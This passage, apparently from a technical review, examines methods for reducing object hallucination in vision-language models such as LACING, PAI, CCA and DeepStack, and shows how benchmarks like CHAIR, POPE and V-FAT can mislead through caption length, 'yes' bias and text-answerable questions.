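$$\log\hat p(y\mid v)=\log p(y)+\lambda\,\bigl[\log p(y\mid v)-\log p(y)\bigr]+\text{constant}.$$

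In practice, the method applies this to the output scores, using the placeholder run for p(y). The formula is the general contrastive one with λ − 1 in place of λ, so λ = 1 gives the ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues found that λ between 1.5 and 2.0 worked best.

### What each part contributes

The main experiments retrain the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on its original data. All the results below except one figure use greedy decoding. TextVQA has questions about writing in images, and MM-Vet has open-ended questions, with answers graded by GPT-4. The last column gives the percentage of image descriptions in the Object HalBench benchmark that mention an object not in the image.

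| Version | TextVQA | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Responses with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.05 | 64.4 | 31.1 | 46.71 |
| Dual attention alone | 46.03 | 70.3 | 32.8 | Not reported |
| Guidance alone | 46.77 | 70.6 | 32.0 | 30.36 |
| Both | 46.94 | 72.2 | 33.5 | 27.86 (decoding unclear) |

Guidance alone accounts for 16.4 of the 18.9 points by which hallucination fell. Dual attention seems to add the other 2.5, but this is uncertain because LACING's hallucination figure of 27.86 may come from nucleus sampling (drawing each token at random from the most probable candidates). That figure is from the paper's headline table, which also gives LACING an MM-Vet score of 35.2. The ablation lists the MM-Vet score as a nucleus sampling result, but the headline table compares it with a greedy score of 31.1 for LLaVA-1.5. If 27.86 is also a sampling result, dual attention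 adds only 1.3 points, since guidance alone reached 29.14 with sampling. Zhao and colleagues also report the best result across values of λ, which favors their method in comparisons with baselines that have no such setting.

The effect of guidance is much more robust and appears with both kinds of decoding. With guidance, the thirteen-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate fell from 47.1% to 28.3%. VCD slightly raised the smaller model's rate under greedy decoding, to 47.4%. A variant of guidance that replaced the learned vectors with a blank image still achieved about three quarters of the full reduction, reaching 34.4%. None of these hallucination results separates the effect of training with missing images from the effect of the contrast at inference.

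On LLaVA-Bench, dual attention alone gained 5.9 points and guidance alone gained 6.2, but together they gained only 7.8, so their benefits overlap. The benchmark has 60 questions and an AI grades the answers, so differences of a point or two mean little. The larger model's result is also unclear, because the paper reports a gain of 11.8 points, from 72.5 to 84.3, but the complete method scores 78.5 in its ablation.

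The TextVQA result counts most against dual attention. Zhao and colleagues withheld the machine-read text that LLaVA-1.5's developers had supplied with the questions, so the model had to read the writing from the image, and dual attention alone made no difference. The encoder may have lost small letters before attention could help. If so, something other than better reading of fine detail must explain the gain on LLaVA-Bench.

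With both parts active, POPE scores rose by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. The score on MMVP, which asks about pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically, rose from 26 to 32. The method also reduced the share of LLaVA-NeXT responses with a hallucinated object from 13.8% to 7.9%. The POPE and LLaVA-NeXT results don't show how much of the improvement came from dual attention.

### The pruning test

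Zhao and colleagues offer one experiment as direct evidence that dual attention makes the deeper layers use the image. They used FastV, a method for speeding up vision-language models, to remove half of the image tokens in those layers, then reran LLaVA-Bench.

| Model | Complex reasoning | Conversation | Detailed description | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.5 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 64.4 |
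| LLaVA-1.5, pruned | 79.8 | 54.1 | 46.7 | 63.9 |
| Dual attention | 83.2 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 70.3 |
| Dual attention, pruned | 10.7 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.5 |

They conclude that the retrained model uses visual information in all its layers. Those layers clearly depend on the image tokens in some way, but losing visual information doesn't seem enough to explain such a complete collapse. A model that had only missed part of the picture would still write sensible sentences and get some answers right. Half of the image tokens were still there, and the early layers had processed all of them. Yet scores on the three kinds of question, which had ranged from 59 to 83, all fell to near 10, within half a point of each other. That is about as low as a model can score, because GPT-4's grades start at 1 out of 10 and the benchmark divides them by the grade of the reference answer.

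A broken computation would explain these scores better, and the dual formula could plausibly cause one. Suppose pruning removes two of the four image tokens in the example row. In ordinary attention, the image share falls from 12.4% to 6.6% and every remaining weight grows by about 7%. In dual attention, the image softmax must still sum to 1, so the weight of each remaining image token doubles from 25% to 50%. This change never occurred in training, and it recurs in every head of every pruned layer. A mismatch between the pruning code and the new masks would also break the computation.

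The complete LACING model can run with the placeholder instead of the image, which provides a simple control. Half an image contains at least as much information as no image, so if the pruned model scores below the placeholder run, pruning has damaged more than the model's access to the image. A second control is to keep the picture in the input and ask the pruned model questions that don't need it, such as what the capital of France is. A model that has only lost visual information should still answer them.

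Neither control would show what information the deeper layers use from the image. To test this, one could keep the number of tokens constant and replace the image tokens in the deeper layers with tokens from an edited copy of the image, in which the banana is red instead of blue. If the answer changes to "red", the model gets the color from the image tokens in those layers.

### Renumbering the image

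Other researchers have kept the single softmax and changed the image tokens' position numbers, which affect the attention logits. LLaVA-1.5 numbers the image patches row by row, so the top left patch is 576 steps from the first word of the question and the bottom right patch is one step away.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, tested whether this matters by training LLaVA twice, once with the numbering reversed. They pasted objects at different places in an otherwise fixed picture and asked both models whether each object was there. The ordinary model did better on objects in the lower part of the picture, and the reversed model on objects in the upper part. Because only the numbering differed, this is good evidence that position affects what the model reports. Both models also did poorly along the bottom row, so distance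 is not the only influence.

Their remedy, CCA-LLaVA, numbers the patches by concentric square from the edge to the center, which reduces 576 positions to 12. It also changes the mask so that central patches can attend to the outer ones. *MCA-LLaVA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead counts horizontal plus vertical steps from the nearest corner, which gives 23 positions. Both methods require retraining. The table shows their results on long captions with greedy decoding.

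| Method | Model | CHAIR_S before | CHAIR_S after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.2 | 43.0 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
| MCA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.0 | 38.0 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| MCA | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.0 | 37.2 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| MCA | InternVL-7B | 45.8 | 44.9 | 79.1 | 80.3 |

Captions stayed almost the same length in the two tests on the smaller LLaVA-1.5, so shorter captions don't explain the reductions there. But the reductions are modest compared with PAI's, and they nearly disappear on InternVL.

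Shorter distances may not be the reason for the improvement. One variant of MCA has only 12 positions, as few as CCA, but its CHAIR_S was 52.4, worse than the unmodified model's. The numbering scheme clearly affects results, but bringing the image closer to the question is not enough to improve them.

The large POPE gains in both papers mostly reflect weak baselines. Xing and colleagues report that average accuracy on MSCOCO images rose from 81.4% to 86.9%, but they took the first figure from the VCD paper. *SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original VCD experiments used sampling, which lowers scores on yes-or-no questions. With greedy decoding, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 reaches an F1 of 87.4 on the random split in *ClearSight* (2025) and 89.0 in *Revisit What You See* (2025), while CCA-LLaVA scores 86.7. *MCA-LLaVA* lists an average F1 of 79.3 for the unmodified model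 and 86.0 for the modified one, but the three scores that LLaVA-1.5's developers published average 85.9.

### Cross-attention and injected features

The use of a separate softmax for the image predates LACING. Flamingo, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, inserts extra cross-attention layers into a language model. In these layers, text queries attend only to image keys and values, so the image receives all the attention. A learned gate, which starts at zero, then controls how much of the result is added to the text vectors. Dual attention resembles ungated cross-attention built into the model's ordinary layers, with the same learned matrices for image and text tokens. In either design, the image's share of attention doesn't measure how strongly the image affects the answer.

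Some errors may start in the encoder. When Huang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 images of random noise and asked POPE questions, it often reported cars, chairs and tables. They attribute these answers to the encoder, although a language prior would produce the same ones.

Some recent models supply more of the encoder's information by adding it at several depths. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one such technique, DeepStack. The final encoder features enter Qwen3-VL as image tokens, as usual. Features from each of three intermediate encoder levels pass through a separate small network, and the model adds the results to the image positions in the first three decoder layers. DeepStack adds information to the image tokens instead of raising their weight, and it leaves the sequence length and the attention formula unchanged.

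The evidence that it helps is mixed. In the Qwen Team's ablation, it raised the average benchmark score from 74.7 to 76.0. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) found that it sped up training but didn't meaningfully improve performance. The average over ten results was 42.8 with and without it.

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models use the injected features at all. They took 64 photographs and recolored an object in each from red to blue. They then supplied the recolored version through either the input tokens or the deeper layers, supplied the original through the other route, and asked for the object's color.

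| Model | Answers changed by editing the input tokens | Answers changed by editing the injected features |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepStack model | 5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B and 32B | 65–74% | 0% |

Two models with the same basic design thus relied on opposite routes. But the injected features in Qwen3-VL still affected its answers. On synthetic striped shapes, conflicting injected features switched 20% of the 32B model's answers when the input image was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred.

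A route can also decide the answer in a conflict without being necessary. The original DeepStack model was still at least 76.1% accurate on questions about object attributes with either route set to zero, compared with 79.5% with both. Du and colleagues conclude that you can't tell what a route does from the architecture or from accuracy on ordinary images, and that each trained model needs its own test. The same caution applies to dual attention. However, the experiment by Du and colleagues uses conflicting versions of an image, so it doesn't measure whether a model prefers the image to the text.

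### The cost of retraining

PAI can be applied to a trained model, but dual attention, guidance with a learned placeholder, and new position numbers have to be part of training. For LLaVA-1.5, that means repeating both training stages, the first on 558,000 image-caption pairs and the second on 665,000 instruction examples. Zhao and colleagues used eight A100 graphics processors and report that training took about as long as for the original model. The placeholder adds 2.4 million parameters to the model's seven billion. Like PAI's contrastive stage, guidance needs a second pass through the model for every generated token.

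A lighter version of LACING updates only the feed-forward networks, about 7% of the parameters by the paper's count. It scored 71.2 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 72.2 after full retraining.

These costs are low because LLaVA-1.5 is a small project by current standards. Liu and colleagues built it with academic computing resources and public data. Qwen3-VL was trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, so in practice only its developers could retrain it with a different attention formula. Zhao and colleagues say they could not test newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL because the models' developers had not fully released the training data and details. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) has since released a fully open training framework for a more capable model, but its instruction-tuning dataset has 22 million examples, 33 times as many as LLaVA-1.5's.

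## What the standard benchmarks can and cannot show

POPE and CHAIR scores can improve even if a model makes no better use of the image. A model can improve its CHAIR score by naming fewer objects in its captions, and its POPE score by answering "yes" more often if it used to say "no" too often. Some broader benchmarks include many questions that a model can answer without seeing the image.

### Shorter captions

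A caption that names fewer objects has fewer chances to name a wrong one. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) measured how much this matters for their own method. They looked for heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose attention to the image drops around hallucinated objects, switched off candidates one at a time, and kept the 32 with the largest effect on the hallucinated words. They fine-tuned only those heads and added a controller that makes object words less likely whenever the heads' average share of attention to the image falls below 0.08.

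On 400 MSCOCO photographs, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37.0% to 23.0%. But the captions shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The fine-tuning encourages short captions because its preferred answers are the short ones that people wrote for MSCOCO. To see how much of the gain came from shorter captions, Sandhu and colleagues repeated the test with three limits on the number of generated tokens.

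| Token limit | CHAIR_S, unmodified | CHAIR_S, modified | Words, unmodified | Words, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0 | 21.5 | 49.5 | 27.9 |
| 80 | 36.5 | 23.0 | 60.8 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 51.3 | 21.5 | 84.2 | 43.7 |

The modified model has a lower CHAIR_S at every token limit, so cutting captions off doesn't fully explain the reduction. But the two models' captions still differ in length under the same limit, and the unmodified model's CHAIR_S nearly doubles just because it writes more. The captions are closest in length when the modified model is limited to 128 tokens and the unmodified model to 64. The gap is then 6.5 points, compared with about 30 when both are limited to 128. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the 64-token limit stops the unmodified model partway through its description.

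The choice of heads clearly mattered. On another 200 images, fine-tuning the selected heads lowered CHAIR_S to 10.0%, while fine-tuning randomly chosen heads in the same layers left it at 40.0%, no better than the baseline. But the selected heads could have this effect by influencing how many objects a caption mentions, so controlling for caption length alone is not enough. The controller discourages object words and gives the model no new information from the image. Used alone, it still lowered CHAIR_S from 37.0% to 31.0% with captions as long as before, although the fall in CHAIR_I was not statistically significant.

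*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for length by dividing CHAIR_S by the average caption length. Its decoding method, SAFE, penalizes words whose probability barely rises when the model sees the image. On LLaVA-1.5, the length-adjusted CHAIR_S was 0.60% with SAFE and 0.62% with ordinary beam search, which keeps several candidate captions as it writes. SAFE produced 16.0 hallucinated tokens per 100, compared with 16.2 for beam search. On Shikra, SAFE's length-adjusted CHAIR_S was 0.74%, worse than the 0.60% for VCD and the 0.59% for OPERA, which penalizes a particular attention pattern during beam search.

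However, dividing CHAIR_S by length can be unfair to short captions, because CHAIR_S counts a caption only once however many hallucinations it has. If every word had an independent 1% chance of being a hallucination, 39.5% of 50-word captions and 63.4% of 100-word captions would contain at least one. Dividing by length gives 0.79% per word for the short captions and 0.63% for the long ones, although the error rate is the same. The number of hallucinated tokens per 100 avoids this problem, and by that measure SAFE's advantage over beam search is tiny.

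A lower CHAIR score is much more informative if recall does not fall. In two independent tests of PAI's attention edit on LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell with almost no loss of object F1, so the model was not just naming fewer objects. Whatever its cause, this improvement is useful to anyone who needs reliable captions.

CHAIR still covers only part of what people count as hallucination. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, asked annotators to mark wrong objects, counts, attributes, relations and text in the responses of four models. Across 50 images per model, the correlation between CHAIR_I and the number of errors the annotators found ranged from −0.32 to 0.04, partly because CHAIR_I is a rate and the annotators' figure is a count. Using the raw number of hallucinated objects raised the correlation for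 LLaVA-1.5 to 0.32, but the correlation stayed near zero or negative for the other three models. These estimates are rough because the samples are small. The alternative metric the paper proposes reached only 0.22 to 0.33.

### More "yes" answers

POPE's yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of caption length, but its scores depend on how readily a model answers "yes". Suppose a test asks about 100 objects that are in the images and 100 that are not. The easy version uses absent objects that are unlikely in the scene, and the hard version uses ones that would fit it. The table groups the questions by the probability that a hypothetical model assigns to "yes".

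| Probability of "yes" | Objects present | Objects absent, easy version | Objects absent, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 70 | 5 | 15 |
| 40% to 50% | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Below 40% | 15 | 90 | 60 |

If the model answers "yes" whenever it gives "yes" a probability above 50%, it gets 82.5% of the easy version right. Lowering the threshold to 40% corrects 15 answers and makes 5 correct ones wrong, which raises accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5% and F1 from 80.0 to 87.2. The probabilities haven't changed, so the model is no better at telling present objects from absent ones. On the hard version, the same change lowers accuracy from 77.5% to 72.5%, while F1 stays at about 75.6.

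In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang argue that contrastive decoding improves POPE scores by making models answer "yes" more often. They tested VCD and SID, a variant whose contrast run keeps only a few low-attention image tokens. With greedy decoding on MSCOCO's random split, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of questions, although "yes" is correct for half. VCD raised the rate to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial split with images from the GQA dataset, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

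The answers shift toward "yes" because the contrast run, which uses a noisy image, favors "no". On MSCOCO's random split, the model answered "yes" only 28.2% of the time in that run. Subtracting the run's scores therefore raises "yes" relative to "no".

Yin, Si and Wang then built two sham methods that were not designed to improve the model's use of the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO images, in percent.

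| Method | Accuracy, random split | "Yes" answers, random split | Accuracy, adversarial split | "Yes" answers, adversarial split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 83.6 | 42.6 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 81.9 | 53.1 |
| SID | 87.9 | 42.4 | 82.3 | 47.9 |
| Sham: added instruction | 87.6 | 40.2 | 83.7 | 44.0 |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.6 | 50.1 |

Changing nearly tied answers to "yes" beat VCD on both splits. This doesn't prove that VCD works the same way, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. The stronger evidence is that VCD shifted answers toward "yes" on every split and lost accuracy where the model had little or no bias toward "no". VCD also didn't help with captions, where it raised CHAIR_S, a measure of object hallucination, from 21.6 to 25.4 under greedy decoding.

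The conclusion does not apply to every form of contrastive decoding. In *BTS*, Shin (2026) compared two forms on the same 7,200 POPE questions, using greedy decoding. With a noisy image as the contrast input, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the adversarial split fell from 83.6% to 80.7%, and 131 answers changed from "no" to "yes" while 42 changed the other way. With no image in the contrast input, as in PAI's second stage, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.5%. False "yes" answers fell from 141 to 125 and false "no" answers from 253 to 247. Shifting the yes/no threshold alone can't reduce both kinds of error, so the model got slightly better at separating present from absent objects.

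The gain was small, though, and did not extend to captions. Contrast with the image removed shortened LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions from an average of 83.6 words to 69.8 but raised CHAIR_I from 25.7 to 28.2. The type of change also differed by model. In a version of LLaVA-NeXT, all 69 POPE answers that changed went from "no" to "yes", and Shin warns against treating the higher accuracy there as evidence of less hallucination.

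### Sampling that becomes nearly greedy

Some of the gains attributed to contrastive decoding come from comparing it with sampling, which is a weak baseline. If a model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, greedy decoding always answers "no", while sampling answers "yes" 8.8% of the time. If "no" is correct, those "yes" answers are errors caused by the randomness of sampling.

Here "yes" is 9.6% as probable as "no". This is below VCD's plausibility cutoff of 10%, so sampling with the cutoff always gives "no". Yin, Si and Wang tested the cutoff without any contrast on LLaVA-1.5-7B with GQA images.

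| POPE split | Sampling | Sampling with the cutoff | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| Adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 |

The cutoff accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain on the popular and adversarial splits and a little over half on the random split. The choice of baseline can make a bigger difference than the method. On a subset of MSCOCO's random split, Shin's unmodified model reached 88.2% with greedy decoding, more than the 87.7% originally reported for VCD with sampling.

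Yin, Si and Wang did not test attention re-weighting or dual attention. Their point about "yes" answers applies to any method evaluated on POPE, but the direction of the shift has to be checked for each method. Moving attention away from the system prompt, for instance, made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" less often. Their criticism about sampling applies only when a paper adds a cutoff or takes its baseline from a sampled run, because an attention edit alone removes no candidate tokens. It does not affect PAI's main CHAIR results, which use greedy decoding on both sides of the comparison.

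POPE can still show that a method helps a model detect objects, if the paper reports false "yes" and false "no" answers separately. POPE does not test for instruction bias.

### Questions that need no image

Broader benchmarks test more than object detection, but a model that scores well on them is not necessarily using the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and asked four leading models from late 2025 the questions without telling them the images were missing. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological, and the others cover academic subjects and videos.

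Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. They also often described images that nobody had supplied, which the paper calls mirages. According to Asadi and colleagues, accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy that images added. The table shows results for two of the models. Its column for accuracy without images uses the number of correct answers reported in the paper.

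| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 25% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 20% |

All these scores without images are well above guessing, so the text of the questions clearly reveals a lot about the answers. But the headline comparison includes lucky guesses in the score it attributes to the text. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 22.9 points above guessing without images, and images added 28.1 points. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, images added more than the model scored without them, which contradicts the claim that they added less in every case. The counts come from a later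 stage of the study and may reflect separate runs.

The wording of the test also affects accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A baseline that asks for guesses can therefore understate how much a model gets from the text.

They also trained a three-billion-parameter language model, which cannot accept images, on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. This shows how well a model trained on the benchmark can predict its answers without images, but it doesn't show that the vision-language models used the same patterns, since they weren't trained on those questions and answers.

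To make the benchmarks fairer, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, leaving about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck. Three models guessing independently at random would eliminate 58% of four-option questions. Because all three models got the remaining questions wrong using only the text, those questions probably include many whose wording suggests a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored below random guessing.

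Removing the images from a benchmark measures how well a model can score using only the text. A high score means that a small gain on the benchmark could come from better use of the text. It is not in itself evidence of text bias, because a model that can answer without the image may still use it when it is there.

### Objects and relations

POPE and CHAIR test only whether a model gets the objects in an image right. A model can recognize a man, a cake and candles and still wrongly report that the man is blowing the candles out. In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger attention to the image helps with such relations between objects. They raised the strength of a PAI-style edit on LLaVA-1.5 and measured the model's scores on POPE and on Reefknot, a benchmark of questions about these relations.

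POPE's F1 rose steadily by a total of 3.11 points. The Reefknot score improved slightly under a mild edit, then returned to about its starting value. F1 can rise just because a model answers "yes" more often, as in the invented example, so the POPE gain may overstate the improvement on objects.

In one paper's main comparison, PAI raised LLaVA-1.5's score on Reefknot's yes-or-no questions from 64.4 to 64.7. Nine other existing methods, including VCD and OPERA, gained 0.3 to 1.0 points. On Hal-Eval's relation test, PAI raised accuracy from 52.7% to 55.1%. Extra image attention can therefore help with relations, but a gain on POPE does not reliably predict how much.

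Gong and colleagues suggest that relation errors occur when the model keeps attending to the same parts of the image. In 500 descriptions with a wrong relation, attention moved less between words than in 500 correct ones. They then made LLaVA-1.5 carry part of its attention pattern over from one step to the next. At the strongest setting, the Reefknot score fell from 64.4 to 47.7. A control that made attention equally concentrated without carrying anything over lowered the score only to 55.9, so concentration alone did not explain the drop. PAI also made attention move less, as Jung and colleagues had found for uniform boosting in captions.

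IVE strengthens image tokens whose attention has just risen and slightly weakens those that have dominated for a while. It raised the Reefknot score to 67.2. Its apparent gain on POPE is much larger, from 83.29% to 90.53%, but 83.29% is the same figure the VCD paper reported for sampling on the random split. With a greedy baseline like Shin's, the gain would be about two points.

### Six methods under one protocol

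Papers differ in prompts, length limits and decoding, so *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods with greedy decoding on the same three models. VCD and M3ID use contrastive decoding. CAAC adjusts attention to image tokens, and AGLA adds scores from a second run on a partly masked image. CEI and AFTER change the model's internal vectors. The table gives the caption results for LLaVA-1.5. The F1 column uses 100 minus CHAIR_I as precision.

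| Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | F1 | Tokens per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.6 | 14.8 | 79.6 | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| VCD | 53.8 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 102.0 |
| M3ID | 56.2 | 15.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 94.4 |
| CAAC | 38.2 | 12.1 | 74.4 | 80.6 | 78.4 |
| AGLA | 55.2 | 14.7 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 101.3 |
| CEI | 31.0 | 9.5 | 68.6 | 78.0 | 75.3 |
| AFTER | 39.6 | 10.5 | 76.5 | 82.5 | 96.6 |

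CEI has the best CHAIR_S but the worst F1, and the reverse is true of M3ID. Fazli and colleagues call this pattern risk suppression, where a method reduces false claims by reducing how much the model claims overall. The description fits CEI and CAAC on this model. It fits AFTER less well, because AFTER lowered CHAIR_S by 7 points and recall by 3, while its captions got longer.

The pattern also varies by model. On LLaVA-NeXT, CAAC lowered CHAIR_S from 33.0 to 30.0 and left recall unchanged. Fazli and colleagues conclude that no method both reduced hallucination and improved caption coverage, but AFTER did both slightly for LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER. The share of responses with a hallucination fell from 31.3% to 30.3%, and coverage rose from 48.7% to 51.4%. However, AFTER had learned its adjustments from AMBER data, so this test favors it.

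Another benchmark, MMStar, has 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen because the text alone does not give away the answer. Overall accuracy rose in only 5 of the 18 combinations of method and model, by at most 1.8 points. Accuracy on fine-grained perception fell in 14 of the 18. Individual differences of two or three points mean little, because each category has only 250 questions and the unmodified models scored just 32% to 34% overall, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Still, there is no sign of a general improvement in how the models use images.

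The comparison also has limits. Fazli and colleagues kept each method's published settings and did not tune them for models that the original papers had not tested. AGLA's code sampled its answers by default on some models, which puts it at a disadvantage against a baseline that uses greedy decoding. All three models are old by current standards.

Li and colleagues compared four other mitigation methods in conversations where an automated examiner asked follow-up questions, sometimes about things that were not in the image. Only RLAIF-V, which trains a model on feedback from another AI model, consistently reduced hallucination. The other three did about as badly as the models they modified, or worse. Human annotators also checked single-turn captions from LLaVA-1.5 and found an average of 1.60 errors per caption without OPERA and 2.48 with it.

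## Tests in which the image and the text disagree

In a conflict test, the image supports one answer, while the accompanying text or the model's language prior suggests another. Researchers know both answers beforehand, so they can separate errors that match the text or prior from other errors.

Some tests rely on the language prior to suggest the wrong answer, some put it in the prompt, and some do both.

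### V-FAT's three levels

V-FAT, which Wang and colleagues released in January 2026, uses all three approaches. It starts from about 800 counterfactual images in two earlier collections, VLind-Bench and WEIRD. Vision-language models turned each image and its question into six items, one multiple-choice and one open-ended at each of three levels, and another model checked the results. The benchmark has 4,026 items.

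| Level | Image | Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unusual | Neutral question | Language prior |
| 2 | Ordinary | States something false about the image | Instruction bias |
| 3 | Unusual | States what is usually true | Both together |

The design leaves out ordinary images with neutral questions, so it can't show how much a false statement lowers scores at level 2. A model that scores 60% at that level might have scored 60% or 95% on the same images without the statement. Comparing levels 1 and 2 doesn't isolate the statement's effect, because both the image and the prompt change. Comparing levels 1 and 3 works better, because both use unusual images and only the prompt differs.

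Wang and colleagues score each level with the Visual Robustness Score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and trap avoidance. If A is the share of correct answers and T is the share of trap answers, then

$$\text{VRS}=\frac{2A(1-T)}{A+(1-T)}.$$

Suppose two models both answer 60% of the questions correctly. One gives the trap answer 30% of the time and scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 / 1.3 = 0.65. The other gives it 10% of the time and scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72.

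The model with the better score also makes three times as many other errors, 30% compared with 10%. At a given accuracy, the score rises whenever a different wrong answer replaces a trap answer. A model that gets 30% right and never gives the trap answer scores 0.46, while one that gets 45% right and gives the trap answer every time it is wrong scores 0.45. This makes sense for a measure of resistance to text, but a high score doesn't mean that the model sees well. The formula treats all correct answers alike, and a trap answer is wrong by definition, so the score cannot penalize answers that are right only by luck, although Wang and colleagues say it does.

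### Results for twelve models

The table gives accuracy in percent. MC stands for multiple choice and OE for open-ended.

| Model | MC, level 1 | MC, level 2 | MC, level 3 | OE, level 1 | OE, level 2 | OE, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.1 | 78.8 | 95.4 | 80.5 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 49.0 |
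| Seed 1.6 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 50.7 | 57.6 | 62.9 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.1 | 80.1 | 78.5 | 70.5 | 45.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 40.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.1 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 70.5 | 48.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 75.8 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 67.7 | 44.7 | 59.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 77.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 50.0 | 59.6 |
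| InternVL3-78B | 66.9 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.0 | 46.4 | 40.4 | 56.6 | 60.9 | 47.7 |

When the prompt for an unusual image also stated what is usually true, open-ended accuracy fell in all twelve models, by 3 to 13 points. Multiple-choice accuracy fell in ten of them. This is V-FAT's clearest result, and it suggests that a misleading prompt adds to the effect of the language prior.

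Gemini-3-Flash is one of the two exceptions, and its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 92.1% to 95.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that some models detect a strong conflict and return to the visual evidence. But the rise may amount to only ten questions, because all but one of the percentages in the table correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 302, the number of scenarios in VLind-Bench, and not out of 671, a sixth of 4,026. Gemini's open-ended accuracy fell from 80.5% to 77.5%.

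GPT-5.1 did best on ordinary images with a false prompt. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it relies strongly on instructions. A simpler explanation is that its language prior supports the correct answer for these images.

The error breakdown in V-FAT also calls for caution. It shows models answering 59.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly and giving the trap answer to 31.9%. But the twelve models' multiple-choice scores in the table average 72.6%, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same answers.

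### Separating text bias from poor vision

Wang and colleagues recommend testing dual attention and attention re-weighting on V-FAT, but they did not run either test. They say that V-FAT separates failures of perception from text bias, but acknowledge that it can't show whether general failures, which often exceed 40% in open models, come from the encoder, the connector (the projector in LLaVA) or the language model.

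V-FAT varies whether the misleading cue comes from the model's prior, the prompt or both, so it can separate the effects of the two sources. But it doesn't test whether the model can see the unusual feature, so a wrong answer could come from poor vision rather than text bias.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, deal with part of this problem by testing simpler abilities first. In one example, the unusual image shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The model has to pass these steps:

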